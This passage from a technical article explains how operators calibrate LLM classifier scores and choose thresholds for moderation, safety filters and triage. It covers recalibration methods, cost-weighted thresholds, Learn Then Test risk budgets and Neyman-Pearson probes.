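To get finer scores, the researchers average the possible values of each digit, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model writes "95", but gave the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the second a 60% chance of being 5 and a 40% chance of being 0. The average first digit is 8.7 and the average second digit is 3, so the score becomes 87 + 3 = 90. On the film reviews, this method raised the number of distinct scores from 8 to 630, and setting aside 28.1% of the reviews was then enough for 98% accuracy. The average calibration error barely changed, from 0.235 to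 0.234, so the finer scores still need correcting. If the provider doesn't give token probabilities, averaging four written answers separates right labels from wrong ones about as well, but costs four times as much.

Scores from System One models can also be too coarse. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) found that Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01. The threshold of about 0.002 in the study-screening example lies between the two lowest scores Jev can give.

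Another way to get fine-grained scores is to have the model compare cases in pairs. In *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025) first told two models that a wrong yes had worse consequences than a wrong no, but this had no useful effect. They then had the models choose the likelier yes from each pair, and used the Elo system from chess to turn wins and losses into ratings. GPT-4o-mini's ratings had an AUROC of 0.93 for grammatical sentences and 0.88 for clinical claims. But the ratings took 10 to 20 rounds to settle, and each round takes about as much computation as classifying every case once. An Elo rating is also not the probability that a case is a yes, so choosing a threshold still requires labelled cases.

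### Recalibrating on labelled cases

To recalibrate a model's scores, an operator needs labelled cases that were not used to train the model or refine the prompt. The operator collects the model's score for each case and fits a function that converts scores into observed frequencies. The software then applies this function to every new score and compares the result with the threshold. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* (Yang and Bi, 2025) describes three common choices of function.

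Temperature scaling, which Hu used on content moderators, only rescales the log-odds. Multiplying them by 0.59 turns 0.05 into 0.15 but leaves 0.5 unchanged.

Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, so it can correct scores that are all too low or all too high. Adding 1.21 turns 0.05 into 0.15 and 0.5 into 0.77.

Isotonic regression requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Suppose equal numbers of cases have scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and their true rates are 15%, 12% and 30%. The first two rates are in the wrong order, so the method gives both groups their average, 13.5%, and leaves the third at 30%.

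*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared calibration methods on model judges and found Platt scaling the most robust default. Isotonic regression overfitted when the scores took few distinct values, as probabilities written out by a model often do.

Yang and Bi also propose including costs in the recalibration. In their cancer example, underestimating a risk by ten percentage points is five times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount. Recalibrating this way may suit a patient who reads the number directly. But it pushes uncertain estimates upwards, so software that then applied a 5:1 cost ratio would count the difference in costs twice.

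Recalibration can't improve a model's ranking of cases, and accurate probabilities may show that the model isn't good enough to use. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), deferring a support ticket cost 1 and routing it wrongly cost 5, so routing was worthwhile only if it had at least an 80% chance of being right. After recalibration with isotonic regression, seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt routed none of the 1,000 tickets. The eighth routed 19, all correctly, which lowered the total cost by 1.9% compared with deferring every ticket.

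### Choosing the cheapest threshold directly

An operator can also try many thresholds on the labelled cases and keep the one with the lowest weighted error total, as Yamin and colleagues suggest for triage. For each threshold, the software multiplies the number of misses by c_FN and the number of false alarms by c_FP, then adds the results. The method needs only a ranking, so it also works with Elo ratings and with severity scores such as FlexGuard's.

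The ticket study shows why the result can differ from the one the formula gives. It also used the same costs to test a conventional classifier based on word frequencies.

| Threshold | Tickets routed | Share of those routed correctly | Average cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
| 0.60 | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| 0.70 | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
| 0.80 | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
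| 0.90 | 33.7% | 99.4% | 0.673 |

The formula's threshold of 0.80 cost 18% more than a threshold of 0.60. Judging from the figures, the classifier was right about 85% of the time on tickets with scores between 0.6 and 0.7, so it was underconfident and routing those tickets was worthwhile. The costs in the table come from test tickets, so an operator choosing a threshold in advance might not have picked exactly 0.60.

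This method can be unreliable when true cases are rare. If the labelled set contains only 20 threats and the cost ratio is 10:1, missing one threat counts as much as ten false alarms, so a single oddly worded post can move the threshold a long way. A different cost ratio also requires a new threshold, though the operator can find it using the same labelled cases.

### Limiting the harmful share of what passes

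Some operators would rather limit one kind of error than decide how many false alarms a miss is worth. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* considers systems that must either block a doubtful case or let it through, because nobody is available to review it. The operator sets a risk budget, the largest acceptable share of true cases among those let through.

The method, Learn Then Test, starts with a list of thresholds chosen on separate data. For each threshold, starting with the lowest, the software counts the labelled cases that would pass and the true cases among them. It then calculates the probability of finding so few true cases if their real share were exactly at the limit. If this probability is 10% or less, the software accepts the threshold and tries the next one. It stops at the first threshold that fails and uses the highest one it accepted. If it accepted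 none, it blocks everything.

Suppose the limit on the share of true cases among those passed is 5%, and 100 labelled cases would pass at a given threshold. If one of them is a true case, the probability of seeing one or fewer at a true rate of 5% is 3.7%, so the software accepts the threshold. If two are true cases, the probability of seeing two or fewer is 11.8%, so the software rejects the threshold even though the observed share is 2%.

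The researchers tested the method on harmful prompts, attempts to hijack a model, unsafe behaviour by AI agents, and document relevance. They compared it with two simpler rules in 282 settings, made up of 47 pairs of model and dataset, each tested at six limits from 5% to 50%. The table leaves out settings in which a rule produced no threshold or passed no test cases.

| Rule | Settings measured | Exceeded the limit | Average excess, in percentage points | Largest excess, in percentage points |
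|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the scores and set the threshold equal to the limit | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 | 73.3 |
| Choose the threshold with the fewest false alarms that met the limit on labelled cases | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 | 3.5 |

The second rule exceeded the limit about half the time because it tends to choose a threshold at which the observed share is just below the limit. The real share is then about as likely to be above the limit as below.

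Learn Then Test was safer partly because it often found no acceptable threshold. At a limit of 5%, it found one for only 10 of the 47 pairs. Fine-tuning a small open model called Kev for 37 minutes on about 10,000 examples raised the number of settings with an acceptable threshold from 13 to 31, out of 36. Learn Then Test can also be more permissive than trusting the scores. For Jev on one set of moderation prompts with a limit of 15%, it raised the share of harmless prompts that passed from 68.7% to 96.8%, and harmful prompts made up only 12.8% of what passed.

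The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases and future cases are independent draws from the same population. The software needs enough passed cases, but no minimum number of true cases. If none of the passed cases is a true case, 45 are enough for a limit of 5% and 22 for a limit of 10%, although the researchers always required at least 25.

Rare harms need a much lower limit on the share of passed posts that are harmful. If 1% of posts are harmful, a filter that passes everything already meets a 5% limit. A 0.1% limit would require at least 2,302 passed cases with none harmful. In the test data, 44% to 67% of cases were true ones, so the results are weak evidence about rare harms.

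A 5% limit on the share of passed posts that are harmful applies to their average risk, whereas the 0.05 threshold from a cost ratio of 19:1 applies to each post separately. Suppose 90 posts each have a 2% chance of being harmful and another 10 each have a 30% chance. Passing all 100 meets the limit, because the average is 4.8%, but at 19:1 the software should flag the 10 riskier posts.

### Limiting the share of true cases missed

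A Neyman–Pearson classifier limits the share of true cases it misses. Chaudhary, Vega and colleagues built such classifiers in *LLM Representations for Enhanced Asymmetric Error Classification* by training linear probes on the activations of open-weight models. They held out half of the true cases from training and used that half to set the threshold. They aimed for a miss rate of at most 10%, with 95% confidence.

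The software ranks the held-out true cases by score and sets the threshold so that very few of them are missed. With 100 cases, it can miss at most four, and with 29 it can't miss any. Fewer than 29 can't support the guarantee, because a classifier that misses 10% of true cases would still catch all 28 about 5.2% of the time.

Stricter limits require many more true cases. To be 95% confident of at least 95% recall, a reviewer needs at least 59 known relevant papers, all above the cut-off. Lowering the allowed miss rate from 5% to 1% raises that number to 299. If 1% of posts are harmful, an operator would have to label about 30,000 random posts to find 299 harmful ones.

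The table shows four of the 12 combinations of task and model. The d′ values are rough estimates from the error rates, under the usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width.

| Task and model | Missed and false alarms, model's own answers | Missed and false alarms, probe | d′, own answers | d′, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, Llama Guard 3 1B | 51% and 3% | 8% and 38% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
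| Unsafe replies, Llama Guard 3 8B | 46% and 4% | 9% and 29% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Relevant medical sentences, Qwen-2.5 14B | 36% and 19% | 11% and 41% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Relevant database columns, Qwen-2.5 7B | 62% and 4% | 9% and 11% | 1.4 | 2.6 |

For unsafe replies, the probes changed the balance between the two errors but were no better at telling safe replies from unsafe ones. A lower threshold on Llama Guard's own token probabilities might have worked equally well, but Chaudhary and colleagues didn't test one. For database columns, the probe was much better at telling the two classes apart.

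Across the 12 combinations, the probes missed 5% to 14% of true cases, exceeding the 10% limit in six. The violations were small, as the researchers note, but each should have had at most a 5% chance of happening. That guarantee assumes the cases are independent. All six violations occurred in tasks where many test prompts came from the same query, including one with 1,880 prompts from 20 queries. Similar prompts tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. Choosing the best of many layers may also have weakened the guarantee.

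A fixed limit on misses can be a poor substitute for a cost ratio. With Llama Guard 3 8B, the probe avoids 37 misses in every 100 unsafe replies and adds 25 false alarms in every 100 safe ones. If half of all replies are unsafe, as in the test, the probe is worthwhile when a miss costs more than about 0.7 times as much as a false alarm. If only 1% are unsafe, a miss must cost more than about 67 times as much.

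Free software can set thresholds with guarantees of this kind. MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention* is a worked example in which a judge checks for made-up answers and abstains when its score falls between two thresholds. The judge abstained on 8% of the test answers. Of the answers it labelled as made up, 87% were, compared with 81% when the thresholds were chosen without a safety margin. The judge's scores were simulated, so the example demonstrates the software and not the ability of any model.

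### Why sampling temperature is no substitute

Many providers let users set a sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. This setting uses the same arithmetic as temperature scaling, but it changes what the model writes instead of correcting a recorded score.

Suppose a model gives "flag" a probability of 20% for one post and 80% for another. At a temperature of 1, it flags them in 20% and 80% of runs. At a temperature of 2, these figures become 33% and 67%, so the model catches the doubtful post more often but also misses the obvious one more often. Lowering the threshold on the original probability to 15% would flag both posts every time.

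*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether temperature moves the criterion without changing discrimination, as payoffs do in experiments with people. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2, giving 168,000 answers in all. Cacioli used each answer's average token probability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

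The criterion moved with temperature, but so did discrimination. From the lowest temperature to the highest, AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 while accuracy fell, in one Llama model from 59.2% to 33.6%. Cacioli attributes the higher AUROC to temperature spreading out the probabilities, not to better knowledge. The additional mistakes may also be easier to recognise, because random sampling produces answers to which the model assigns low probability.

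The models were small and the task was not classification, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But the basic problem still applies, because a higher temperature changes the answers themselves, unlike an external threshold, which changes only what the software does with them.

### Changing base rates, scarce labels and varying costs

A threshold that works today may fail when the mix of cases changes. If only the base rate changes, Elkan's formula can correct the probabilities without new labels. The Rogan–Gladen formula can estimate the new base rate from the number of posts the filter flags, provided the filter's true-positive and false-positive rates haven't changed.

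Those rates will change if users adopt new slang, attackers learn to avoid the filter or the provider updates the model. The operator then needs new labels. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* recommends periodic recalibration or another adjustment for such shifts, because its guarantee no longer applies after them. The new labels must include a random sample of the posts that the filter passed, because reviewing only flagged posts would not reveal the misses.

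Collecting enough labels is expensive when true cases are rare. Platt scaling needs fewer labels because it estimates only two numbers. An operator can also label more of the high-scoring cases, where true ones are more common, and weight each case to correct for the uneven sampling. However, the simple guarantees above don't allow for such weights, and labelling high-scoring cases provides little information about the harmful posts that a model fails to recognise. Using no labels is riskier still. Cruz and colleagues found at least one well-calibrated model for each of their five tasks, but which model it was varied by task, and only labelled data could identify it.

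A single threshold is also wrong when costs differ from case to case, as they do for the bank in Elkan's example. Software can calculate a threshold for each purchase from its amount. This requires calibrated probabilities, because a threshold chosen directly for one cost ratio cannot be used to work out the right threshold for another.

The probabilities must also be calibrated within each group of cases, not just overall. On the income task, one Mixtral model scored Black people 0.17 lower on average than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. A single threshold would treat the two groups differently, and recalibrating on everyone together would not remove the gap. A bank would have a similar problem if its model overestimated fraud only in small purchases.

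The cost of an error sometimes depends on a detail in the text, such as whether the target of a threat is a child. The operator can ask the model about that detail in a separate query and have the software look up the costs in a table to set the threshold, but a wrong answer will produce the wrong threshold. A table can't cover circumstances that nobody anticipated. A model that weighs the costs itself could take them into account, but the operator would have to test whether it does so consistently.
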